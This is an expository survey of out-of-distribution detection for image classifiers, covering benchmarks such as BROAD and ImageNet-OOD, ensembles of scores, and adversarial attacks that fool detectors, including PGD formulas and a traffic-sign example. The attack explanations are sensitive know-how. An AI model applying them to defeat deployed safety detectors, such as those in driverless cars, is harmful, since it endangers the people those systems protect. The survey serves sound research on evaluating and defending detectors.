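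Some natural assumptions are too weak to identify ordinary inputs from the training examples. One is that ordinary inputs fill a convex region, so that anything between two ordinary inputs is also ordinary. Suppose nearly all ordinary inputs lie on the edge of a circle. Joining the training examples produces a polygon inside the circle, which misses almost all of the edge however many corners it has.

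Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and the usual benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between ordinary and OOD inputs. This would explain why detectors test well despite the pessimistic theorems, but it would also mean that the test results depend on the choice of data. Engineers who use the ball method have to choose τ themselves, because ordinary data contain no information about how close OOD inputs will come. They may have grounds for an estimate when OOD inputs arise by accident, but an attacker can make the gap as small as they like by slightly altering an ordinary input.

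## A test of detectors on five kinds of shift

Most benchmarks for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection test only whether a detector flags new classes. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested existing detectors on a wider range of inputs, using a benchmark they named BROAD. Detectors that detected new classes very well often did little better than chance on other kinds of shift, and some rated the shifted images as more ordinary than unshifted photographs.

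### The benchmark and its results

BROAD treats ImageNet photographs as in-distribution (ID) and compares them with twelve OOD datasets, which cover five kinds of shift:

- New classes: photographs from three existing collections of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes
- Adversarial perturbations: ImageNet photographs altered by two standard attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, which can change each pixel by up to 5% of its range
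- Synthetic images: pictures of ImageNet classes made by two image generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion
- Corruptions: blur, noise, snow and extra brightness, all at the highest strength in a standard set
- Multiple labels: photographs in which at least two ImageNet classes take up much of the picture

Guille-Escuret and colleagues believe that nobody had tested the last kind before. A classifier that must choose one label cannot correctly describe a photograph with objects from several classes. If a system that looks for dangerous objects sees a knife next to a hat and answers "hat", it will treat the scene as safe. The team took 2,000 of these multi-label photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Because COCO differs from ImageNet in other ways, they also made a control set of COCO photographs that each contained only one of the chosen classes. The softmax score had an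 AUROC of 72% on the multi-label photographs and 53% on the control set, so it was mainly responding to the additional objects.

The team tested 17 scores on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and on a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. They did not tune any score on OOD examples, although one method's default settings came from earlier tuning on new classes. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for some of the scores on the vision transformer.

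| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Multiple labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| Energy | 95.5 | 59.7 | 65.9 | 83.8 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| ViM | 95.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
| DICE | 55.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 61.2 | 72.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
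| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 | 73.8 |
| Ensemble of eight scores | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

ViM adds an extra logit that grows when an input's features depart from their usual directions of variation. DICE computes an energy score from only the most important connections in the last layer. ViM did very well on new classes but only slightly better than chance on adversarial inputs. The all-layer Mahalanobis score was the best on adversarial inputs and the worst on multi-label photographs.

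The results also depended on the network. The last-layer Mahalanobis score had the highest average of any single score on the vision transformer, but the third-lowest on ResNet-50. A Mahalanobis score that used only the first block of layers had an AUROC of 89% for snow on ResNet-50 and 7% on the transformer.

### Why a score can rank inputs backwards

An AUROC far below 50% means the score responds to the shift, but in the wrong direction. At 26.1%, the score ranks a random multi-label photograph as more ordinary than a random ImageNet photograph about 74% of the time. Engineers could reverse the score to detect these photographs, but its AUROC on corruptions would then fall from 95.6% to 4.4%.

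The energy score relies on unfamiliar inputs producing low logits, as images from new classes usually do. But an attack that pushes the classifier towards a confident wrong answer tends to raise the logit of a wrong class, which also raises the energy score. PGD images computed against the vision transformer cut its accuracy from 85% to below 1%. The energy score's AUROC on them was 25%, meaning that it usually rated them as more familiar than in-distribution images. ViM, which also uses the logits, scored 27%. On AutoAttack images computed against ResNet-50 and then shown to the transformer, the energy score reached 77%. Its adversarial average of 59.7% makes it look like a weak but usable detector and obscures its failure on the PGD images.

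The all-layer Mahalanobis score includes early layers, which respond to fine detail such as edges and textures. Noise and adversarial perturbations disturb this detail, and the score detected heavy noise almost perfectly. Two familiar objects side by side have normal edges and textures, which likely explains why the score misses them. It is less clear why the score rates these images as more familiar than in-distribution ones. This may be because the features of a picture with several objects are roughly an average over those objects, and averages tend to be less extreme than the values averaged.

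BigGAN images show another way a score can fail. ResNet-50 correctly classified 89% of them, compared with 74% of real photographs, probably because the generator tends to produce typical examples of each class. The network was often more confident about the generated images than about real photographs, so the softmax score's AUROC on them was 41%. A service that checks whether photographs are genuine would still need to flag these images, though one that only needs the right label might not.

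### Combining the scores

Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined several scores into one detector. For the vision transformer they chose eight, so each photograph became a list of eight numbers, s. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, a density made by adding several bell-shaped clusters:

p(s) = Σ π_i N(s; μ_i, Σ_i),

where π_i is the weight of cluster i, μ_i its centre and Σ_i its covariance matrix. They used ten clusters and fitted them to correctly classified photographs from a held-out set of 45,000. The detector flags an input if p(s) is low.

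This addresses some of the backward rankings, because an unusually high energy score is now as suspicious as an unusually low one. The mixture can also detect unusual combinations of scores. Suppose two scores have a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary photographs. A photograph on which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average is unremarkable, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2.4 from the centre. If one is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the other 1.5 below, neither score is unusual by itself, but the squared distance is 45 and the density is almost two billion times lower.

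On the vision transformer, the ensemble's average AUROC was 84.4%, against 77.6% for the best single score. For a given kind of shift, it rarely beat the best single score by much, if at all, but it did not do very badly on any of them. On ResNet-50 the gain was smaller. The paper reports it as four percentage points, but its table includes a single score, SHE, that averaged 71.9%, only two points below the ensemble's 73.9%. Running the full ensemble took between 10 and 14 times as long as running the classifier alone. A version with five fast scores added only 19% to 25% to the running time and still averaged 82.7% on the transformer.

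There is some reason to think the ensemble would also help against a kind of shift that nobody anticipated. The team fitted the mixture to ordinary photographs alone, and chose the scores and the number of clusters by how well they predicted the classifier's mistakes on such photographs. None of the five shifts directly shaped the detector, so all five are held-out tests.

However, the ensemble uses only an input's scores. If a new kind of input produces the same combinations of scores as ordinary photographs, the ensemble's AUROC on it will be 50%, however good the mixture is. Adding more scores makes this less likely but can mask a useful one, because the extra scores vary on ordinary photographs too and the threshold has to allow for that variation. On ResNet-50, the GradNorm score reached 76% on BigGAN images, while the ensemble that included it reached 48%.

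Other attempts to combine scores have had mixed results. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax score, which improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on new classes. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) points out that training a second model to weigh the scores would require a representative set of outliers, which developers do not have. Simple averages are also unreliable because the scores have differently shaped distributions. The paper instead converts each score to a p-value, in effect the share of ordinary inputs that look at least as suspicious, and combines the p-values with a correction for correlated scores. This puts the scores on a common scale, but at least one still has to respond to the new shift. If the p-values treat only low scores as suspicious, attacked images with high energy scores will still get through.

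### Searching for the most deceptive natural-looking image

Even a broad benchmark tests only the images it contains. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched for natural-looking OOD images that a detector would score as close to ID as possible. Their ID images came from CIFAR-10, and their OOD images were house numbers and celebrity faces. They varied the OOD images by moving, rotating, scaling and slanting them, by changing their colours, and by creating new ones with an image generator trained on the same OOD dataset. The search adjusted only five numbers for the geometric changes, four for the colours and 64 for the generator, compared with the 3,072 pixel values in each image.

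Let g(z) be the image produced by the settings z, and f the detector's suspicion score, which in this paper is higher for OOD inputs. The search draws settings with a probability proportional to e^(−f(g(z))/T), so it favours images with low suspicion scores. At each step it tries a small random change to z. It always keeps a change that lowers the score, and keeps one that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The experiments used T = 1, at which the search keeps a one-unit increase 37% of the time. Accepting some increases helps it escape from images whose scores are low only compared with those of close neighbours. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps for each test and kept the least suspicious image from each search. They needed only the detector's scores, not access to its internal workings.

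The table shows AUROC in percent for four of the detectors on house numbers, first on the unaltered test images and then on the images found by the search.

| Detector | Unaltered | Geometric changes | Colour changes | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| GOOD | 94.3 | 56.5 | 66.4 | 51.5 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

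GOOD's training is meant to guarantee resistance to small pixel changes, but it did not protect against rotation and scaling. CSI did much better, probably because its training includes similar geometric and colour changes. Even so, its AUROC on faces fell from 89% to 48% when the search used generated images. Three detectors that all scored above 99% on the unaltered house numbers therefore differed greatly in how easily the search could fool them.

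Each detector failed on particular kinds of images. The Mahalanobis detector accepted pink and cyan images with high confidence. SSD repeatedly accepted generated faces of white women with blond hair, and ACET accepted faces with a certain expression. A standard test set might contain too few such images to affect the average.

These results show that deceptive images exist and are easy to find, but not how often they would occur by accident. A search makes thousands of attempts and can find even rare failures, so an AUROC measured on the images it finds is not comparable with one measured on ordinary images. The low AUROCs matter most to someone who expects an attacker to search for such images.

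Yoon and colleagues also tested whether images that fooled one detector would fool another. They often did when the two detectors had similar designs. But outlier exposure and CSI, which work differently, each detected the images that best fooled the other. This supports combining dissimilar detectors, though a search run against the combination might still find images that fool it.

### New classes or wrong answers

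BROAD counts an image as OOD if it comes from one of the shifted datasets, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly. Other researchers use different targets. In new-class detection, the detector should flag an input only if its class is absent from the training data. In failure detection, it should flag whatever the classifier gets wrong, including difficult ID inputs. For example, if a classifier trained on cats mislabels a cat in fog, the detector should flag the image only in failure detection.

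Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, suspected that detectors could succeed on the usual tests of new-class detection partly by reacting to style, because the new-class photographs often come from a different source than ImageNet and look different. They therefore picked 31,807 photographs in 637 new classes from the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They removed classes that overlapped in meaning with those 1,000, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream, and classes that people could not reliably tell apart, such as violas and violins.

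When style was held nearly constant, newer detectors lost their advantage over softmax. Across 13 convolutional networks, the average AUROC on an older dataset of new classes was 84.6% for softmax, 88.9% for ViM and 90.1% for ASH-B. On ImageNet-OOD, the figures were 79.8%, 79.8% and 79.5%. For failure detection, the softmax score beat the other eight scores in every comparison.

Yang and colleagues also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. ViM rated the ostrich as more ordinary than 99% of the new-class photographs before the zoom, but only 62% afterwards. In another check, they ran the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so a sound detector should perform at chance. The detectors instead tended to flag blurry images as OOD and rate noisy ones as ordinary, so part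 of their response to corruption does not depend on what a network has learned. On ImageNet-OOD, the detectors stayed near chance.

The maximum logit did slightly better than softmax at new-class detection and worse at failure detection. The team found that it made misclassified ImageNet photographs look more ordinary but did not make new classes look any more suspicious. For example, a photograph with logits of 9, 9 and 1 has a softmax score of only about 0.5 because two classes are tied, but its maximum logit is still high, at 9. The photograph is ID, so accepting it counts as a success in new-class detection, even though the classifier has a good chance of being wrong about it.

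Failure detection warns operators of likely mistakes and avoids arguments about what counts as a new class. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, which may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as either a new class or an unfamiliar kind of animal. But the set of inputs that count as failures changes whenever developers retrain the classifier, and new-class detection still helps them decide what data to collect next. An alarm can also be useful when the classifier is right. Guille-Escuret and colleagues note that detecting a failed attack can be valuable for security.

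The choice of target can change the results drastically. When Guille-Escuret and colleagues counted every brightened photograph as OOD, the softmax score's AUROC on the vision transformer was 63%. When they compared only the misclassified brightened photographs with correctly classified ordinary ones, it was 92%. The softmax score was still poor at detecting failures on PGD images computed against the transformer, which make the classifier confidently wrong. For these images, the same change of target raised the AUROC only from 27% to 31%.

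Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found that the two targets can favour opposite kinds of score. GRAM, which checks statistics of the features at several layers, separated ID photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of about 90%, whether or not the classifier had labelled the ID photographs correctly. But it did no better than chance at separating correct from incorrect answers on ID photographs. The softmax score reached 85% on that task, but only 68% at separating misclassified ID photographs from OOD ones. An operator who wants both kinds of warning may need two detectors with separate thresholds.

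### Whether the inconsistency persists

Results from 2026 are similarly inconsistent. In *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026), ViM had an AUROC of 94% on standard OOD datasets for ImageNet and 38% on adversarial inputs. A newer score called SCOPED had 48% on the standard datasets and 79% on adversarial inputs.

Kozyra and Reinert propose a score that should react mainly to changes that affect the classifier. It combines an estimate of how the density of the training data changes around an input with a measure of how the classifier's output changes there. In a simple test, a network had to predict x₂ − x₁. The score responded little when both numbers shifted equally, which left the right answer unchanged, and strongly when the difference changed. On handwritten digits, the score stayed near zero when they moved the digits sideways and rose with the error rate when they rotated the digits.

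An extended version reached 77% on attacks and 85% on the standard datasets for ImageNet. Its overall average of 80%, which gives attacks twice the weight of the standard datasets, was the best of the methods tested. With the weights reversed, the Mahalanobis score would have the higher average, 84% to 82%. To choose between them, engineers would need to know how often each kind of input will occur, which they usually do not.

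Krumpl and colleagues found that detector performance differed greatly between datasets even without attacks. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. The category of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of detector and training method for another 21%. The detector SCALE had the best average rank, but its performance varied widely between networks. GRAM ranked second and varied much less. The team suspects that some detectors, including SCALE, are too closely adapted to the standard training method researchers usually use to develop them.

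Distinguishing a new class from a familiar class in an unfamiliar style also remains difficult. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used drawings and other altered versions of familiar classes as ID inputs and ordinary photographs of other classes as OOD inputs. Existing detectors had AUROCs between 50% and 69%. The paper's own method, which relies less on overall appearance, reached 80%, but at the usual threshold, where 95% of ID inputs are accepted, it still accepted more than half of the OOD images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a new method in a similar setting, but a variant of the older ASH method did best.

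The problem also occurs outside photographs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander controlled by a trained program. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. A score based on the density of the lander's states worked best for a stuck actuator. A different detector worked best when the simulation's physics changed, though it could be slow to detect the change.

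Anthony and colleagues showed that which anomalies a detector misses can depend on what the classifier has learned to look for. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright in chest X-rays, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, but when they darkened the hearts in the training images, it detected dark squares better. They also tried to reduce the effect in skin photographs with ink marks, using colour charts to find the feature directions most sensitive to colour. Removing these directions narrowed the gap in detection between ink colours for several detectors. The correction carried over from colour charts to ink marks, though the team already knew that colour was the cause.

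## Attacks aimed at the detector itself

The attacks in BROAD targeted the classifier, and the benchmark measured whether an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector caught the resulting images. An attacker can also target the detector itself. Researchers have sometimes drawn conclusions about this second kind of attack from tests of the first.

### Two ways to fool a detector

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates attacks on the detector with a system that recognizes traffic signs. In one kind of attack, the attacker slightly alters an OOD image, such as a picture of a mailbox, so that the detector accepts it. The classifier can only output traffic-sign labels, so a car may brake for a stop sign that isn't there. The attacker doesn't need to fool the classifier separately, because every label the classifier can give a mailbox is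 wrong.

An attacker can also alter an in-distribution (ID) image, such as a stop sign, so that the detector rejects it. The classifier may label the sign correctly, but the system discards the label and the car may not stop. Such false alarms can also overwhelm human reviewers, and they let the attacker shut down any system whose fallback is to stop. Earlier work had focused on disguised OOD images, and Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to study ID images altered to cause false alarms.

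### How an attacker computes the change

Let s(x) be the detector's score for an image x, higher for images that look familiar. To disguise an OOD image, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise s(x + δ), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where x + δ must also be a valid image. To make an ID image look foreign, the attacker minimises the score instead. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8.

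The textbook method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient ∇s(x) lists how quickly the score rises as each pixel value rises. One step of PGD is

x_{t+1} = Π[x_t + α · sign(∇s(x_t))].

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and takes between ten and a hundred steps, recomputing the gradient each time.

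A simple detector shows why this works so well. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The gradient is the list of weights. With a budget of 8/255, the best attack raises each value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers the rest by the same amount. Each change adds 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.00031, to the score, so all 3,072 changes together add about 0.96.

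If the changes are the same size but have random signs, about half raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The typical shift is √3,072 × 0.00031, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the shift from the computed change. If an OOD image scores 0.5 below the threshold, the computed change moves it well past the threshold, while random noise would have to shift the score by 29 standard deviations to reach it.

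An engineer who adds noise to thousands of images and sees the score barely move may wrongly conclude that small changes can't affect the detector. Stronger noise would not expose the problem either, because shifting the score by 0.96 in a typical trial would take random changes about 1.7 times the full brightness range, which no image can hold. The gap between the effects of random and adversarial changes grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, and reaches a factor of 388 for a standard ImageNet input with 150,528 values.

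Real detectors are close enough to linear over small changes for the attack to succeed, though PGD recomputes the gradient at each step because they are not exactly linear. Chen and colleagues took ten steps with a budget of only 1/255, pushing the network towards high confidence in any class on OOD images and towards evenly spread probabilities on ID images. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the softmax score fell from 91.6% to 10.3%. Outlier exposure, one of the best methods without an attack, fell from 98.5% to 25.1%. On a set of German traffic signs, the softmax score fell less, from 98.5% to 73.3%, but its FPR95 rose from 1% to 98%.

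### The 2022 re-test of defended detectors

By 2022, several teams had published detectors meant to withstand such attacks. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argued that the tests of these detectors were too easy. OSAD's designers had attacked only the classifier. Chen and colleagues had tested their detector, ALOE, mainly with changes of 1/255. Other teams had altered only the OOD images, so they had not tested the false-alarm attack.

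The re-test used an end-to-end attack, which follows the gradient of the final detection score through the whole system. When the team altered CIFAR-10 images to fool OSAD's classifier, the classifier's accuracy fell to 42%, but the detector's AUROC was still 81%, close to the 83% it had without an attack. When they altered the images to fool the detector, the classifier was still 78% accurate, but the AUROC fell to 54%. OSAD's designers had therefore measured how well the detector works when the classifier is attacked, which doesn't show how secure the detector is against attacks on itself.

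Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared two undefended systems with five defences:

- Adversarial training, which attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly
- HAT, a variant of adversarial training that gives up less accuracy on unaltered images
- AOE, which adds outlier exposure to adversarial training
- ALOE, which also alters the outliers used in training
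- OSAD, which adds layers that remove noise and trains the network to reconstruct the original image from an altered one

The team trained all five with a budget of 8/255 and attacked them with the same budget, in ten steps of 2/255. The table gives the AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD datasets. Most of the methods can use any of several detection scores, and the table shows the one with the best overall results for each.

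| Method | No attack | ID images altered | OOD images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, undefended | 95.1 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 2.5 |
| OpenGAN, undefended | 97.1 | 47.3 | 42.5 | 26.6 |
| Adversarial training | 80.5 | 46.8 | 50.8 | 20.8 |
| HAT | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| AOE | 79.7 | 52.8 | 58.6 | 29.8 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| OSAD | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |

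Azizmalayeri and colleagues concluded that almost all earlier defences do worse than guessing, which matches the last column of the table, where they altered both the ID and OOD groups. But altering both in effect doubles the budget, because ID scores fall while OOD scores rise. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a mailbox doesn't need to alter stop signs as well, and the team say in their appendix that altering one group at a time is more reasonable in practice. When only one group is altered, four of the five defences in the table beat guessing whichever group it is, though never by much. With half the budget, HAT reached 73% and 74% when the team altered one group and 63% when they altered both. The defences therefore give some protection, but much less than their published results suggested, and they make detection worse when nobody attacks.

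The averages hide large differences between OOD datasets. The team trained HAT on CIFAR-100, used a Mahalanobis score and attacked both the in-distribution and the OOD images. The attack lowered the AUROC from 99% to 94% for handwritten digits, from 88% to 43% for flowers and from 54% to 11% for CIFAR-10, whose photographs are similar to those in CIFAR-100. A small attack budget is enough to hide how OOD images differ from the training data when the difference is small, but may not be enough when it is large. On CIFAR-10, ALOE stayed slightly above 50% for two collections of scenes but scored between 17% and 23% for every other dataset.

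Detectors were harder to protect on larger images. With Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) as the ID dataset, every earlier method in the test fell below 50% even at the smaller attack budget of 4/255, whether the team altered the ID or the OOD images. The team's own defence, ATD, did much better in every case.

### Catching attacks on the classifier

Many detectors notice some images made to fool a classifier. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 post-hoc detectors on such images, without trying to fool the detectors. Their PGD attack, with a budget of 4/255, fooled a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on 99.97% of images. The Mahalanobis score separated the altered images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 99.95%, and the relative Mahalanobis score reached 95%. Twelve of the other fourteen detectors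 scored below 6%. They usually rated the altered images as more normal than the ordinary ones, as also happened with PGD in BROAD.

The Mahalanobis score did well against PGD but not against other attacks. On images from DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, it had an AUROC of 49%, compared with 64% for the energy score. On images from a one-step attack, the figures were 53% and 74%. An image that has only just crossed into another class probably has two nearly equal logits, which makes the network less confident, while its features may have barely changed. A developer who tested with only PGD or only DeepFool would choose or reject the Mahalanobis score depending on which attack they used.

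More recent detectors have not solved the problem. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested 15 existing detectors and its own against ten attacks on four ImageNet classifiers, and averaged each detector's AUROC over the attacks. The averages ranged from 47% to 72%. The paper's detector, also called TriScore, combines an energy score with checks of whether a small change in the features would alter the decision and whether flipping or cropping the image changes the prediction. It had the highest average on every classifier, between 62% and 72%.

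Gursoy and Mansard then attacked TriScore directly. For each ID image, they looked for a change that would make the classifier mislabel it and keep the detector from flagging it, with a weight λ on the second goal. At the threshold they used, the detector flagged 5% of ordinary images. The table shows, for two of the classifiers, the percentage of attacked images that were both misclassified and unflagged.

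| λ | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (detector ignored) | 77.0 | 16.3 |
| 0.25 | 96.0 | 98.9 |
| 0.5 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 97.4 |
| 4 | 24.2 | 21.6 |

An attacker who ignored the TriScore detector succeeded on only 16% of images for Swin-T, while one who took it into account succeeded on 99%. If λ is too large, the attack puts too much weight on evading the detector and too little on fooling the classifier, so a tester who tried only λ = 4 would badly underestimate the danger. With the best λ for each of the four classifiers, the success rate ranged from 86% to 99%. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore does not withstand attackers who target it.

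Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found the same pattern nine years earlier. They re-examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images, from seven papers, and considered three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about it, including its trained parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the method but not the parameters or the exact training data.

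One of the ten methods trains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images from a zero-knowledge attacker. A perfect-knowledge attacker fooled it every time, with changes that were on average only 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. A limited-knowledge attacker trained a substitute on different data and attacked that instead, and 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original.

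Other methods relied on incidental features of the data. One looked for unusual patterns of variation in the pixels and worked on handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner found that it mostly detected changes in the border, which is almost always black in this dataset and which attacks tend to lighten slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the method found no difference between adversarial and original images. Another method flagged images whose features lay in regions with few training examples, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images lay in denser regions than the original images.

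The method that held up best repeatedly switches off random parts of the network and flags an image if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They traced the failure to a badly scaled objective and wrote a new one that required each image to fool many random versions of the network at once. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about five times larger than for an undefended network, but people still could not see them.

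If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported a partly successful defence. A failed attack may only mean that the attacker chose a poor objective, so AUROCs measured under attack are best read as upper limits on robustness. This applies to the 2022 re-test too, although Azizmalayeri and colleagues checked that using more than ten attack steps made little difference for HAT and OSAD.

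### Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier

Detecting adversarial images is closely tied to classifying them correctly, which is notoriously difficult, though many researchers hoped detection would be easier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector that withstands changes up to ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2.

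Tramèr's "detector" is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or refuses.

1. Run the detector on the image received. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 of the one received for any that the detector accepts, and return the label it gives there.

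Suppose the detector is robust up to a distance of 8 on a photograph of a cat, and an attacker alters the photograph by 4. If the detector accepts the altered version, it must label it "cat". If the detector rejects it, the search looks for an accepted image within 4 of the altered version. It always finds one, because the original photograph is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label, so the answer is again "cat". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

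Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector's reported results implied 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9, measured as straight-line distance. If that were true, the detector would yield a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, but the best classifier at the time reached 30%. Of the 14 defences he examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, though none of their papers had claimed such a breakthrough. One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis detector, introduced by Lee and colleagues in 2018. Tramèr thought the detection results were probably wrong, mostly because the designers had tested against fixed attacks and not against attackers who adapt.

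The theorem doesn't prove that any particular defence fails. The search in step 2 is far too slow to run on a real network, so a good detector would not give anyone a practical classifier. A detector's results could still be correct if unlimited computing time makes robust classification easier. Tramèr answers that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computation, and that his construction needs no extra data. This is a judgement about the techniques of the time, not part of the proof. Defences with mathematical guarantees give it some support, since the best guaranteed detector he cites had 37% accuracy at 8/255 and the best guaranteed classifier had 39% at 4/255, almost exactly the relation the theorem suggests.

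The proof also requires a true measure of distance, in which two changes of size 4 never combine into a change larger than 8. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, which doesn't have this property, so the theorem doesn't apply to stickers on a road sign. It also doesn't apply to the disguised mailbox, which is an OOD image, because it covers only altered ID images, for which a correct label exists.

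### Whether to flag an altered ID image

Tramèr counts a system's refusal to classify an altered image as a successful defense. By his definition, a system that refused to classify any altered stop sign would be perfectly robust. Chen and colleagues would count each of those refusals as a successful attack. The definitions differ on whether an in-distribution image is still in-distribution after someone alters it.

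Some argue that a detector should accept the image as in-distribution because a change too small to see leaves its meaning intact, so a stop sign is still a stop sign. Chen and colleagues define the perturbations they study in this way, and apply the same rule to images made to fool only the classifier. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) call it an error to treat such images as OOD, because doing so causes needless alarms.

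Chen and colleagues also use an experiment to argue that altered images are closer to ID than to OOD. They attacked classifiers with a budget of 1/255, and detectors flagged only 4% to 13% of the altered CIFAR-10 images, at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary ones. This evidence is weak, because a detector that is bad at detecting attacks would give the same result. Lorenz and colleagues used a larger budget and a different dataset, and found that the Mahalanobis score separated altered images from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

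Other researchers want detectors to flag adversarial images. Gursoy and Mansard count every altered image as OOD, as the BROAD benchmark does, because the attack has changed how the classifier behaves. Lorenz and colleagues take a position in between. They describe adversarial images as altered ID data, not as data from a completely different distribution, but still score detectors by how many of these images the detectors flag.

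Whether a detector should flag an in-distribution (ID) image that an attacker has altered depends on whether the classifier still labels it correctly. If it does, flagging the image gives the attacker a way to disable the system. Requiring the detector to accept altered ID images therefore makes sense only when the classifier can label most of them correctly, as an adversarially trained one is meant to do. But most post-hoc detectors are attached to ordinary classifiers, which projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks fool nearly every time.

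The choice of definition also affects how to read published results. An AUROC of 95% on images made to fool the classifier is excellent if the detector should flag them, but under the other definition it means the detector rejects inputs it should accept.

### What a real attacker knows and controls

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters and can set every pixel. The first assumption can be realistic, because developers often add post-hoc detectors to networks that anyone can download, and the code for many detectors is public. An attacker who recognises the network may lack only the detector's threshold.

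Keeping a detector secret gives some protection. *RAID* (2025), a study of detectors that identify AI-generated images, computed attacks against one detector and tried them on six others. Their success on another detector depended largely on whether the two had similar architectures, so an unusual design may block an attack prepared on a common one. But Carlini and Wagner showed with substitute models that an attacker who knows the design can succeed without the parameters. An attacker who doesn't know the design can try to fool several designs at once, or search using only the detector's scores, as Yoon and colleagues did. Their search took thousands of queries, so hiding the scores and limiting repeated attempts makes such an attack much harder.

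Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the strongest attacks. *AD²* (2026), which proposes a detector for driverless cars, accepts that attackers could adapt to such detectors but suggests that the computing demands and real-time conditions may make this infeasible. This is plausible for an attacker who must compute a new change for every video frame, but less so for one who can prepare a sign in advance and leave it by the road. Lorenz and colleagues recommend testing against adaptive attackers as the last of four levels, but do not think withstanding them should be the ultimate goal of OOD detection. That may be reasonable for a detector meant only to catch accidental anomalies, as long as nobody presents it as a defence against attacks.

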